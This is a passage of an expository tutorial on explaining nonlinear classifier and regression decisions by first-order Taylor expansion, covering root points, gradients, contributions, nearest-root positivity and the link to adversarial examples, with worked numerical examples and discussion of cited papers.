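# Explaining a nonlinear model's decision by local linear approximation: root points, gradients and contributions

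## Linear scores, gradients and the first-order expansion

Local linear approximation explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model computes a score from many input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph or the measurements of a flower. In a linear model each input has a fixed weight, but a nonlinear model, such as a neural network, has no single fixed weight for each input. The method therefore replaces the model near one point with a linear function that closely matches it there, and uses that function to explain the output. The calculus is elementary. Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the resulting numbers and in judging how far the linear function departs from the model.

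A model's *decision function* $f$ maps an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to a real-valued score $f(x)$. In a two-way classifier, the sign of the score gives the decision, such as "cat" for a positive score and "no cat" for a negative one. The inputs with $f(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats this boundary as the state of maximal uncertainty. If a model outputs a probability, subtracting 0.5 gives a score of this kind.

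With more than two classes, each class has its own score, and a score of zero needs a different interpretation. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) assume that the score is never negative and take zero to mean that the object is absent from the image.

### Why a linear score explains itself

A linear score has the form

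$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

A linear score is a sum with one term per input. Input $i$ adds $w_i x_i$, regardless of the values of the other inputs. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* cites this transparency as one of the main reasons linear models are so common in the sciences.

The function $f(x) = 1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ has a score of 6 at the input $(4, 1)$. Of this score, $x_1$ contributes 8, $x_2$ contributes $-3$, and the bias $b$ contributes the remaining 1. The bias does not depend on the input, so it cannot be attributed to $x_1$ or $x_2$, and their contributions add up to 5 instead of 6.

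Many researchers want explanations to satisfy *conservation* (some papers call it completeness), which means that the amounts credited to the inputs sum to the score, or to the change in the score from some reference. Bach and colleagues describe one option, sharing the bias equally between the inputs, which gives 8.5 and −2.5 in the example. But conservation rules out very little. They also construct a bad rule that satisfies it by dividing the score of 6 in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The inputs then receive about 4.4 and 1.6, so the second input seems to support a decision that it counted against. Montavon and colleagues give an even cruder example, a rule that credits the whole score to the first pixel of every image.

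There is another way to deal with the bias, which is to compare $x$ with a second input $\tilde{x}$. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and the bias has cancelled. The second input is the *base point*, and $x_i - \tilde{x}_i$ is the *deviation* of input $i$. If the score at the base point is zero, the base point is a *root point* and the right-hand side accounts for the whole of $f(x)$. In the example $(1, 1)$ is a root point. Only the first input deviates from it, by 3, so the first input receives all 6 points. Measured from zero it received 8. Both figures are correct, each relative to its own base point.

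### The gradient and the tangent plane

The partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes and every other input stays fixed. The *gradient* is the list of all these rates. For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights $(w_1, \dots, w_d)$ at every point. A nonlinear score has no such weights, and its gradient varies from point to point, so an explanation that uses a gradient has to specify the point at which to take it.

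With two inputs one can picture the score as the height of a landscape above a map. The tangent plane at a point is the flat sheet that touches the landscape there and has the same slope in every direction. Close to that point the sheet and the ground almost coincide, and further away they usually part. The first-order Taylor expansion is the same statement in symbols:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon .$$

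The *contribution* of input $i$ is its term in the sum, which is the partial derivative at the base point times the input's deviation. Many papers call this quantity relevance. The *remainder* $\varepsilon$ is the part of the change in score that the first-order terms miss. For a smooth function, its leading part is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x - \tilde{x})^\top H (x - \tilde{x})$, where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes. Near the base point, the remainder therefore shrinks roughly with the square of the distance.

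For example, the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2 - 2$ gives the input $(3, 2)$ a score of 4. The point $(2, 1)$ is a root point because its score is zero, and the gradient there is $(1, 2)$. Each input deviates from the root point by 1, so the contributions are 1 and 2. They sum to 3, which leaves a remainder of 1. This remainder is the product of the two deviations, so it arises only when both inputs change, and there is no obvious way to assign it to either one. For the input $(2.5, 1.5)$, which is half as far from the root point, the score is 1.75, the contributions are 0.5 and 1, and the remainder is 0.25, a quarter of its former size.

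Montavon and colleagues leave the higher-order terms out of their explanations because most of those terms involve several pixels at once, which makes them hard to distribute among the pixels. As a result, conservation does not in general hold for nonlinear functions.

### Networks that are linear in pieces

Many neural networks come close to the linear case because their basic part is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. It adds a bias to a weighted sum of its inputs to get $z$, then outputs $\max(z, 0)$. Its slope is 1 when $z$ is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when $z$ is negative (the unit is off). At $z = 0$ the slope is undefined, and software sets it by convention. When a program computes the network's gradient backwards from the output, the signal passes through every unit that is on and stops at every unit that is off.

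As long as no unit switches on or off, each active unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged and the others output zero. A weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum, so the whole network, however deep, is then a linear score plus a constant. Max-pooling, which outputs only the largest of several values, is also linear while the same value stays the largest. A *linear region* is a connected part of the input space on which such a network has a constant gradient.

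Two units are enough for an example:

$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0).$$

| Units that are on | Score in that region | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| both | $x_1 + 3x_2 - 4$ | $(1, 3)$ |
| first only | $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 4$ | $(2, 2)$ |
| second only | $-x_1 + x_2$ | $(-1, 1)$ |
| neither | $0$ | $(0, 0)$ |

The remainder is exactly zero if the base point and the input lie in the same region, but generally not if a border runs between them. For example, expanding at $(1, 2)$, where only the first unit is on and the score is 2, gives a predicted score of 6 at $(3, 2)$, because the first input increases by 2 at a slope of 2. The true score is 5, because the second unit switches on halfway and reduces the slope to 1. This error cannot be detected from the Hessian, which is zero on both sides of the border. The distance from an input to the nearest border depends on the trained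 network. Many language models use smooth variants of the ReLU, so their scores bend gradually instead of at borders.

The table also shows that the bias problem remains. In two of the regions, the linear score includes a constant of −4, which comes from the units' biases and belongs to neither input.

### Sensitivity and contribution

Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse. *Sensitivity* is how the score would change if the input moved slightly, and the gradient at $x$ measures it. *Contribution* is how much of the score the input accounts for, and calculating it requires a base point and a deviation from that point as well as a slope.

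Sensitivity and contribution can rank inputs in opposite orders even when the score is linear. In $1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$, the score is more sensitive to the second input because its slope is steeper. At $(4, 1)$, with zero as the base point, the first input contributes 8 and the second −3. An input whose value equals its base value contributes nothing, however steep its slope. The rankings are sure to agree only when all deviations from the base point have the same size and the slopes at $x$ match those at the base point.

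In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, published in a journal in 2010, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) explicitly set out to measure sensitivity. Their "explanation vector" for a two-way classifier is the gradient of the predicted class probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. They applied the idea to a standard data set of 150 iris flowers, with a classifier that separated versicolor from the other two species. Because this classifier labels a flower by its nearest neighbours, it has no useful gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and took gradients there. Unlike a single global weight for petal size, the vectors could show both that setosa flowers fell outside versicolor because their petals were smaller and that virginica flowers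 did so because theirs were larger.

The same paper illustrates the limits of sensitivity with three clusters of points in a horizontal row, where the middle cluster belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle cluster's class peaks at the cluster's centre, so the gradient and the explanation vector are zero there, even though horizontal position determines the class. For such cases, Baehrens and colleagues suggest using the Hessian, which recovers the horizontal direction but does not distinguish left from right.

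Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended gradient-based explanation to large image classifiers. They start from a linear score, note that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel, and then approximate the network by its first-order expansion at the image $I_0$. Their saliency map shows, for each pixel, the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels. The maps carry information about where objects are. Using a network trained without bounding boxes, Simonyan and colleagues drew boxes from these maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and reached a top-5 error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

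But the expansion does less work in this derivation than it seems to. If the base point is the image itself, every deviation is zero, and so is every contribution in the sense defined above. The whole score sits in the constant $f(I_0)$. What the map displays is the slope, and the interpretation that Simonyan and colleagues add is the accurate one: it marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. (The 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues credits them with multiplying the gradient by the image. Their own definition of the map contains no such product.)

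*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) explains the difference by what the pixel scores add up to. Scoring each pixel by its squared derivative gives a total equal to the squared length of the gradient, which measures local variation and has no fixed relation to $f(x)$. In the paper's example of a car detector, a map of these scores addresses the question "what makes this image more/less a car?", when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car at all.

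Other papers do not clearly distinguish sensitivity from contribution. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) takes the absolute derivative with respect to one dimension of a word embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word in the model) and, in a single sentence, describes it as both the sensitivity of the decision to that dimension and the amount the dimension contributes. *Saliency Learning* (2019) also equates a bigger gradient with a bigger contribution, but then correctly describes sensitivity as the effect that changing an element would have. The mistake is natural if one starts from the remark that weights define importance in a linear model, which is true only for inputs that deviate equally.

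### From wage gaps to pixels

The idea of multiplying a slope by a deviation is older than its use in machine learning. In 1973 the economists Oaxaca and Blinder each published a method for analysing the gap in average earnings between two groups of workers. Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, set it out as follows. Fit a linear regression to each group, with coefficients $\beta_M$ and $\beta_F$, and let $\bar{x}_M$ and $\bar{x}_F$ be the groups' average characteristics, such as schooling and experience. Then the gap splits exactly into two parts:

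$$\beta_M^\top \bar{x}_M - \beta_F^\top \bar{x}_F = \beta_M^\top(\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_F) + (\beta_M - \beta_F)^\top \bar{x}_F .$$

Differences in characteristics explain the first part of the gap. Each term in this part is a contribution, with the average member of group F as the base point. The second part would remain if both groups had the same characteristics, and economists have used it as a measure of discrimination. The split depends on which group serves as the reference, and Bazen and colleagues note that in general no choice gives a unique measure.

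Economists then extended the method to nonlinear models. *Decomposition Analysis for a Binary Choice Model* (2000) used a Taylor expansion to decompose the difference between two groups' probabilities of making some choice. Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that the original linear formula is a first-order expansion and extended it to a range of nonlinear models, though the extension leaves a remainder. Their later paper with Magdalou removes the remainder using the mean value theorem, which guarantees a point between the two averages whose gradient makes the terms add up exactly. That point is nearly impossible to locate with several variables, so they instead average the derivatives along the straight line between the two averages, which is also exact.

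Bach and colleagues gave the expansion the form that most later work on classifiers starts from. They take the gradient at a root point near the input, so that the whole score is left to be explained:

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = 0 .$$

They had two objections to using the gradient at $x$ itself. First, a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there. For example, adding a constant to $f$ changes every score without changing any gradient. Second, the gradient at $x$ need not point to a nearby part of the decision boundary. It may lead to a local optimum where the score still has the same sign, and then it is a poor guide to what separates this input from those on the boundary.

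## The expansion at a root point and the choice of that point

Expanding the score around a root point gives $\sum_i R_i + \varepsilon$, where $R_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The expansion does not determine which root to use. A nonlinear score of two inputs usually has a curve of roots, and a score of a thousand pixels usually has a 999-dimensional surface of them. Bach and colleagues call the base point a free parameter, and a small example shows how much the contributions depend on this choice.

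### One input, four root points

The function $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$ is zero on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. The input $(1.2, 1.6)$ is at distance 2 from the origin and has a score of 3. The gradient at any point is $(2x_1, 2x_2)$, so the contributions are easy to compute from any root on the circle.

| Root point | Gradient there | Deviation of the input | Contributions | Remainder |
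|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.6, 0.8)$, the nearest | $(1.2, 1.6)$ | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.72 and 1.28 | 1 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(0.2, 1.6)$ | 0.4 and 0 | 2.6 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(1.2, 0.6)$ | 0 and 1.2 | 1.8 |
| $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the farthest | $(-1.2, -1.6)$ | $(1.8, 2.4)$ | −2.16 and −3.84 | 9 |

Only the first input contributes when the root point is $(1, 0)$, and only the second when it is $(0, 1)$. With a root point on the far side of the circle, both inputs appear to count against the score, even though it is positive. The zeros are especially misleading. The second input differs from its value at $(1, 0)$ by 1.6, yet its contribution from that root is zero because the slope in its direction is zero there.

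For this function the remainder equals the squared distance between the root and the input, since the Hessian is twice the identity matrix. The nearest root therefore gives the smallest remainder, though that remainder is still a third of the score. The expansion there divides the rest of the score between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 36 to 64, the same as the ratio of $x_1^2$ to $x_2^2$, which is probably the split most people would want here. Bach and colleagues recommend a root close to the input for precision. For functions in general, a nearby root makes a small remainder likely but does not guarantee one.

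### Testing the case for a root point

Bach and colleagues' first objection to the gradient at the input was that it has no direct relationship to the score. The example supports this. Replacing the −1 in the formula with −2 lowers the score from 3 to 2 but leaves that gradient at $(2.4, 3.2)$. The nearest root moves out to radius $\sqrt{2}$, and the contributions fall to about 0.60 and 1.06.

The objection does not hold for every function. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues describes a class of functions, including ReLU networks without biases, for which $f(tx) = t f(x)$ whenever $t \geq 0$. For these functions, multiplying each slope at the input by the corresponding input value and adding the products gives exactly the score.

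The objection is also made against the slope on its own. If deviations are measured from the nearest root but the slopes are taken at the input, the contributions are 1.44 and 2.56, and their sum of 4 is 1 above the score. With the slopes taken at the root, the sum is 1 below the score. Neither version is more accurate, and slopes taken halfway between the two points would give exactly 3. The argument therefore supports measuring deviations from a root, but gives much less guidance on where to take the gradient.

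The other objection was that the gradient at the input may not point towards a nearby part of the decision boundary. In the circle example it points straight at the nearest root, but it does so less reliably in trained networks. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary that would exist if the region's linear formula held everywhere. The real boundary may lie in another region and run in a different direction.

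Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, measured the mismatch on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the closest boundary point they could find. On ImageNet photographs, the distance between the two vectors was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for one trained to withstand small hostile changes to the image. On the small images of CIFAR-10, the distances were 59.9 and 1.23. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so these vectors are not all of length 1, and part of the drop may come from shorter gradients in the robust networks. Still, the second objection seems right for ordinary networks, and it is much weaker for robust ones.

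Another reason to expand at a root, apart from accuracy, is that a two-way classifier is undecided there. Contributions measured from a root are therefore meant to explain how the input differs from an undecided case. Whether they do depends on which root the search returns.

### Finding a root point

For a linear score $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ there is nothing to search for. The nearest root lies straight down the slope, at

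$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w ,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives this formula in a different setting, the study of attacks on classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier changes its decision. The smallest such alteration leads to the decision boundary, so an attacker who wants to change as little as possible is looking for the nearest root.

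For a nonlinear score, the 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues states the search as a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{\xi} \lVert \xi - x \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\xi) = 0, \quad \xi \in \mathcal{X},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of admissible inputs. One way to approach a solution is to pretend that the score is linear, step to the root of that linear function, compute a new gradient there and repeat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this loop into an attack algorithm in *DeepFool* (2015). On the circle example it works quickly. Starting from $(1.2, 1.6)$, the first step reaches $(0.75, 1)$, where the score is 0.56. The second reaches $(0.615, 0.82)$, with a score of 0.05, and the third lands within 0.0004 of the true nearest root.

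There is no such guarantee for real networks. Montavon and colleagues warn that the search is slow when evaluating the function takes a lot of computation. They add that it may fail because the problem is not convex, so the search can settle on a root that is closer than neighbouring roots but not the closest overall. Wang and colleagues note that finding the exact nearest boundary of a piecewise linear model is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They ran three attack algorithms and kept the closest boundary point found within a time limit. The distance to that point is an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest boundary.

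With several classes, one must first choose which function's root to find. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the example of an image of a 4 that an attacker wants the classifier to read as a 3. The relevant function is the score for 4 minus the score for 3, which is zero where the two classes tie. Contributions measured from such a root explain why the classifier chose 4 over 3. Comparing 4 with 9 instead would change the function, its roots and the contributions.

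Bach and colleagues also propose a search that needs no gradient. It starts from an example $x'$ whose score has the opposite sign to that of $x$. If the score is continuous, it must be zero at some point on the straight line between the two, and repeatedly halving the interval locates such a point. In the circle example, the point $(0.8, 0)$ has a score of −0.36, and the line from there to the input crosses the circle at about $(0.906, 0.424)$. The contributions from this root are 0.53 and 1.00, with a remainder of 1.47. Each opposite-class example yields its own root, and Bach and colleagues suggest keeping the root with the smallest remainder or averaging over several with small remainders.

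Averaging is the natural choice when several roots are equally close. At the centre of the circle the score is −1 and every point on the circle is a nearest root. Measured from $(1, 0)$ the contributions are −2 and 0, and measured from $(0, 1)$ they are 0 and −2, although the two inputs play identical roles. Averaging over the whole circle gives −1 each. The average has to be taken over the contributions rather than the root points, because the average of two root points is usually not a root. For example, the point midway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ has a score of −0.5.

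### Limits on the admissible roots

The choice of the set $\mathcal{X}$ can determine the contributions. The linear score $1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ has a value of 6 at $(4, 1)$. Without restrictions, the nearest root is about $(3.08, 2.38)$, and the contributions are 1.85 and 4.15. If the second input cannot exceed 1, the nearest admissible root is $(1, 1)$, and the contributions are 6 and 0. If the first input is four times the second in all realistic data, the only root that fits this pattern is $(-0.8, -0.2)$, and the contributions are 9.6 and −3.6. The contributions sum to 6 in all three cases, which differ only in the inputs that $\mathcal{X}$ allows.

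For images, the simple restriction is that each pixel must stay between black and white. Montavon and colleagues build such limits into their search, and they use the same idea to set separate rules for choosing roots for single neurons. But most arrays of valid pixel values look like noise, and this restriction does not exclude them. Bach and colleagues raise a related problem for the line search. Natural images are sparse in the space of all pixel arrays, so the images along a straight line from one photograph to its nearest neighbour in another class soon stop resembling photographs. The root on that line is a blend of two scenes, and Bach and colleagues expect it to give poor explanations.

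The network itself also restricts the choice of root. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) argues that in a ReLU network the root must lie in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient in any other region may differ substantially, with no bound on the resulting error. A region may contain no root. Take the two-unit function $f(x) = 2\max(x_1 + x_2 - 2,\, 0) - \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0)$. At the input $(3, 2)$ the score is 5, the nearest root $(2.5, 0.5)$ lies in the same region, and the contributions of 0.5 and 4.5 add up exactly to the score. At $(1, 2)$ the score is 2, but the nearest root $(0.5, 1.5)$ is on the border where the first unit switches off. With the slopes from the input's side of the border, each input contributes 1, which gives the correct total. Software that sets the slope of a ReLU to 0 at the switching point returns a contribution of 0 for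 both inputs.

If a smooth score is never negative, every root is a minimum, so the gradient there is zero and all contributions vanish. Montavon and colleagues assume scores of this kind in their 2015 paper and do not use exact roots in their experiments.

### Why the nearest root never shows evidence against the decision

Montavon and colleagues state that the contributions are always positive at the nearest root. The proof is short and also shows what the contributions measure.

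Suppose $f(x) > 0$, let $\tilde{x}$ be the nearest root in the ordinary Euclidean sense, and suppose that the gradient there exists, is continuous nearby and is not zero. Suppose also that no limit on the admissible inputs is in play at $\tilde{x}$. Minimising a distance subject to $f(\xi) = 0$ is a standard problem with a standard condition for a solution: the deviation must be parallel to the gradient,

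$$x - \tilde{x} = \lambda\, \nabla f(\tilde{x})$$

for some number $\lambda$. Otherwise one could slide along the surface of roots and get closer to $x$. Putting this into the formula for the contributions gives

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \lambda \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\tilde{x})\right)^2 .$$

It remains to show that $\lambda$ is positive. On the straight line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, the score stays positive until the end, because any earlier zero would be a root nearer to $x$. The slope at $\tilde{x}$ in the direction of $x$, $\lambda \lVert \nabla f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2$, therefore cannot be negative. Since $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are different points, $\lambda$ is not zero either. Every contribution is $\lambda$ times a square, so it is positive or zero. If $f(x)$ is negative, the same argument shows that no contribution is positive.

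Two papers that share most of their authors disagree about whether this is a virtue. Montavon and colleagues list positivity among the properties they want in an explanation, and acknowledge that it assumes a model without contradictory evidence. Bach and colleagues want negative values to mark evidence against the presence of the object, but the nearest root cannot produce negative values, whatever the model does.

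The linear score $1 + 2x_1 - 3x_2$ shows the drawback. A larger $x_2$ always lowers this score, yet $x_2$ has the larger positive contribution at $(4, 1)$ when measured from the nearest root, 4.15 out of 6. The shortest move from $(4, 1)$ to a score of zero mainly raises $x_2$, so the actual $x_2$ is low compared with that root, which supports the positive score. Most readers of a heatmap would probably misread the figure as meaning that the value $x_2 = 1$ supports the decision by itself.

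For any linear score, the nearest root gives variable $i$ the share $w_i^2 / \lVert w \rVert^2$, which does not depend on the input. Every input therefore gets the same explanation up to scale, and a variable whose value is zero can receive the largest share. At least for linear scores, then, expanding at the nearest root measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

The shares also depend on the units of measurement. Expressing $x_1$ in units a tenth of the size multiplies its values by 10 and divides its weight by 10. The model's output stays the same, but the contributions change from 1.85 and 4.15 to 0.03 and 5.97, because the same change in $x_1$ now counts for more in the Euclidean distance. Pixels share a common scale, but for a table that mixes ages with incomes, the nearest root point is undefined until someone chooses the units.

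### Sensitivity analysis as a limiting case

Montavon and colleagues also derive the squared-derivative scores of sensitivity analysis from the expansion, by moving the base point very close to the input. Let

$$\xi = x - \delta\, \nabla f(x)$$

with a small positive $\delta$, so that the base point lies a short step downhill. If the gradient stays constant over that step, the expansion becomes

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_i \delta \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\right)^2 .$$

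Each input's term is $\delta$ times the squared derivative with respect to that input. As at the nearest root, the terms cannot be negative because the deviation is parallel to the gradient. But $\xi$ is not a root, and as $\delta$ shrinks, the constant $f(\xi)$ accounts for almost the whole score. With $\delta = 0.01$ in the circle example, the two terms are about 0.06 and 0.10, and the constant is 2.84 out of a score of 3. Montavon and colleagues point out that only the ratio between the terms is meaningful.

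The two formulas are similar. Nearest-root contributions are squared derivatives at $\tilde{x}$ times $\lambda$, and sensitivity scores are squared derivatives at $x$ times an arbitrary constant. After rescaling, the maps can differ only to the extent that the gradient's direction changes between the input and the boundary. In the circle example it does not change, and both methods give the same 36 to 64 split. For the robustly trained networks of Wang and colleagues, it may change little. Searching for a root in such a network would give contributions with a meaningful total, but perhaps a map not very different from the sensitivity map.

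### When the nearest root is an adversarial example

Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building among trees. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged. The deviation then contains only the building, so the contributions fall on its pixels. Montavon and colleagues formalise the root point as the nearest point to the original image with a score of zero.

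Minimising squared distance to find the root point does not produce the intuitive picture, because squared distance penalises one large change much more than many small ones. On a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, changing 100 pixels from white to black gives a squared distance of 100, while changing all 784 pixels by a tenth of the range gives 7.84. If both changes bring the score to zero, the search selects the faint, spread-out one. In a network with hundreds of inputs, the effects of many small changes can add up. For example, if a linear score has a slope of magnitude 0.1 at every pixel, shifting each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 7.84 without altering any pixel noticeably.

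Trained networks are vulnerable in this way. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* reports from the DeepFool experiments that almost all test images lie very close to the decision boundaries of common image classifiers. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, changes of less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to change how LeNet, an early convolutional network, classified more than 90% of the test images. The nearest roots of these images must also be close, and a person would see the same digit in them.

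Bach and colleagues warned in 2015 that a local search can return a root point that looks the same as the original image, and that contributions measured from such a root would be uninformative. The digit is present in both images, so the deviation between them cannot represent its absence. Checking conservation does not reveal the problem, because steep slopes compensate for tiny deviations and the contributions still add up to roughly the score.

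One can object that "uninformative" takes the human eye as the standard. A faint pattern that can reverse the decision is a fact about the model, and perhaps an explanation should reveal it. Wang and colleagues argue roughly along these lines that a faithful explanation of a classifier should capture the direction of the nearest boundary. They tested a map made of the gradient at the closest boundary point, using 1,500 ImageNet images with boxes drawn around the objects. On the ordinary ResNet50, 47% of the map's total weight fell inside the boxes, the same as for the plain gradient at the image. The two maps were also equal or nearly equal on the other three measures.

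That is a poor result for a search that takes so much computation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a single piece of the boundary gives too little information. Averaging gradients between the boundary point and the image did better, at 54%. The test is limited because a box shows where the object is, which may not be what the network used, and Wang and colleagues concede that some boxes miss relevant objects or take in too much. Their map also shows the gradient without multiplying it by the deviation, but the two are parallel at an exact nearest root, so the contributions would follow the same pattern with the gradient values squared.

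A robustly trained network that keeps its decision everywhere within a certain radius of an image has no root point inside that radius, so the deviation between the image and any root point must be at least that large. Distance alone does not determine whether this deviation looks like the removal of an object.

### Reference values for regression

A classifier's zero has a meaning, at least with two classes. A model that predicts a price or a temperature usually has no such point. The price zero is a possible output, but few people wonder why a house costs more than nothing. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the user should supply a reference value $\tilde{y}$ as part of the question. The function to explain is then

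$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y},$$

and its roots are the inputs for which the model predicts exactly the reference value. The contributions carry the units of the prediction, such as dollars or years, which is useful only if they add up, so Letzgus and colleagues regard conservation as crucial here.

Their motivating example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900. Relative to a price of zero, each is responsible for roughly half of the outcome, since either bid alone would have sold the item. If the seller refuses anything below 1,000, only the first bidder contributes relative to that value. The local expansion gives the same result. The nearest root of $g$ is the pair of bids $(1000, 900)$, where the slope is 1 for the first bid and 0 for the second, so the contributions are 100 and 0, with no remainder.

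Letzgus and colleagues object to treating "above 1,000" as a class and explaining the classifier, because many functions share that boundary. For example, the price $P$ and $P^2/1000$ cross 1,000 at the same point, but the second function has a slope of 2 there, so the first bidder's contribution would be 200 instead of 100. The objection also applies to ordinary classifiers, because their scores have no natural units and two models that make identical decisions can give different contributions.

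Changing the reference value moves the roots, and Letzgus and colleagues consider three responses. The first is to pick a new root, which may bias the explanation. The second is to average over many roots, which reduces the bias but takes more computation. The third, available if the reference value lies between 0 and $f(x)$, is to replace $g$ with $\max(0, g)$, so that an old root of $f$ remains a root. This third option doesn't work for an expansion at a single point, because when the reference value is above zero, the clipped function is flat around the old root and every contribution there is zero. Clipping suits methods that compare the model's outputs at several points, and Letzgus and colleagues use it with such methods.

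A closer reference also reduces the expansion's error in simple cases. For the circle function, a reference value of 1 leaves a difference of 2 to explain, and the remainder at the nearest root falls from a third of the total to about a sixth.

The larger demonstrations in the paper adapt or retrain the network for the new reference and then pass the score backwards through its layers, rather than searching for roots in the input. They still show how much the reference matters. One network estimated people's ages from photographs. For a 96-year-old, all the facial features contributed to the high estimate relative to an age of 10, but mainly the area around the eyes contributed relative to 80. Another model predicted the energy needed to break molecules apart into atoms. With a reference of zero, the explanation assigned most of the energy to single atoms, and the bonds were hard to tell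 apart. Letzgus and colleagues then set the reference to the mean energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds. In a paracetamol molecule, the double bond and the aromatic ring now stood out, as a chemist would expect.

Rescaling an explanation made for zero does not give the same result. Letzgus and colleagues compared their methods with this shortcut on five small data sets, using the Shapley value as the standard. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding an input over all combinations of the other inputs. Compared with rescaling, adapting the network's last layers reduced the error by more than 22%, and retraining reduced it by 17%. Because the Shapley value is also a method of explanation, these figures measure agreement with that method.

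### The two-digit experiment of 2015

Montavon and colleagues tested nearest-root contributions on a network small enough to make searching for the nearest root practical. Each 28 by 56 pixel input image showed two handwritten digits side by side, one of them a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had to output 100 if the other digit was from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. It summed the outputs of a single layer of 400 ReLUs, and training kept all biases at zero or below to guarantee that an all-zero input was a root.

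They chose as the base point the nearest point where the score fell below a tenth of its original value. They do not explain why they chose a tenth, but a strict root would have produced blank heatmaps, because the sum of ReLUs is never negative and its gradient is generally zero where the sum is exactly zero.

The nearest-root heatmaps put most of their weight on the digit to be detected. They were cleaner than those of sensitivity analysis, which gave considerable weight to the empty border of the image. But Montavon and colleagues report that the nearest-root totals fell short of the network's output by a large fraction, which they show in a scatter plot without giving a number. The totals from their own alternative, which expands each neuron around its own root, matched the output.

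The shape of the function accounts for the loss. A sum of ReLUs only gets steeper along any line on which it rises, because units that switch on add to the slope and units that switch off were pulling it down. The gradient near the bottom therefore underestimates the climb. With one input, take

$$f(x) = \max(x - 1, 0) + \max(x - 2, 0) + \max(x - 3, 0),$$

which has a score of 6 at $x = 4$. It falls to a tenth of that at $x = 1.6$, where only the first unit is on and the slope is 1. The deviation is 2.4, so the contribution is 2.4. Another 0.6 remains in the constant, and the remaining 3 points, half of the score, come from units that were still off at the base point. In a network with 400 units, many of them may switch on between the base point and the image.

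On a second network with two such layers, the nearest-root heatmaps were noisy as well as incomplete. Montavon and colleagues judged that the search would take too much computation to run on CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, two large ImageNet classifiers of the time.

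## Gradient times input: when the terms add up exactly

Searching for a root point takes a lot of computation, and on the two-digit network the resulting contributions still added up to much less than the score. *Gradient times input* needs no search. It credits input $i$ with $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, taking the gradient at the input $x$ itself but measuring deviations from zero. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) traces the method to a 2016 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who wanted sharper heatmaps. Multiplying by the image often sharpens them, though Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. A better reason to multiply is that, for ReLU networks without biases, the products add up exactly to the score.

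### Networks without biases

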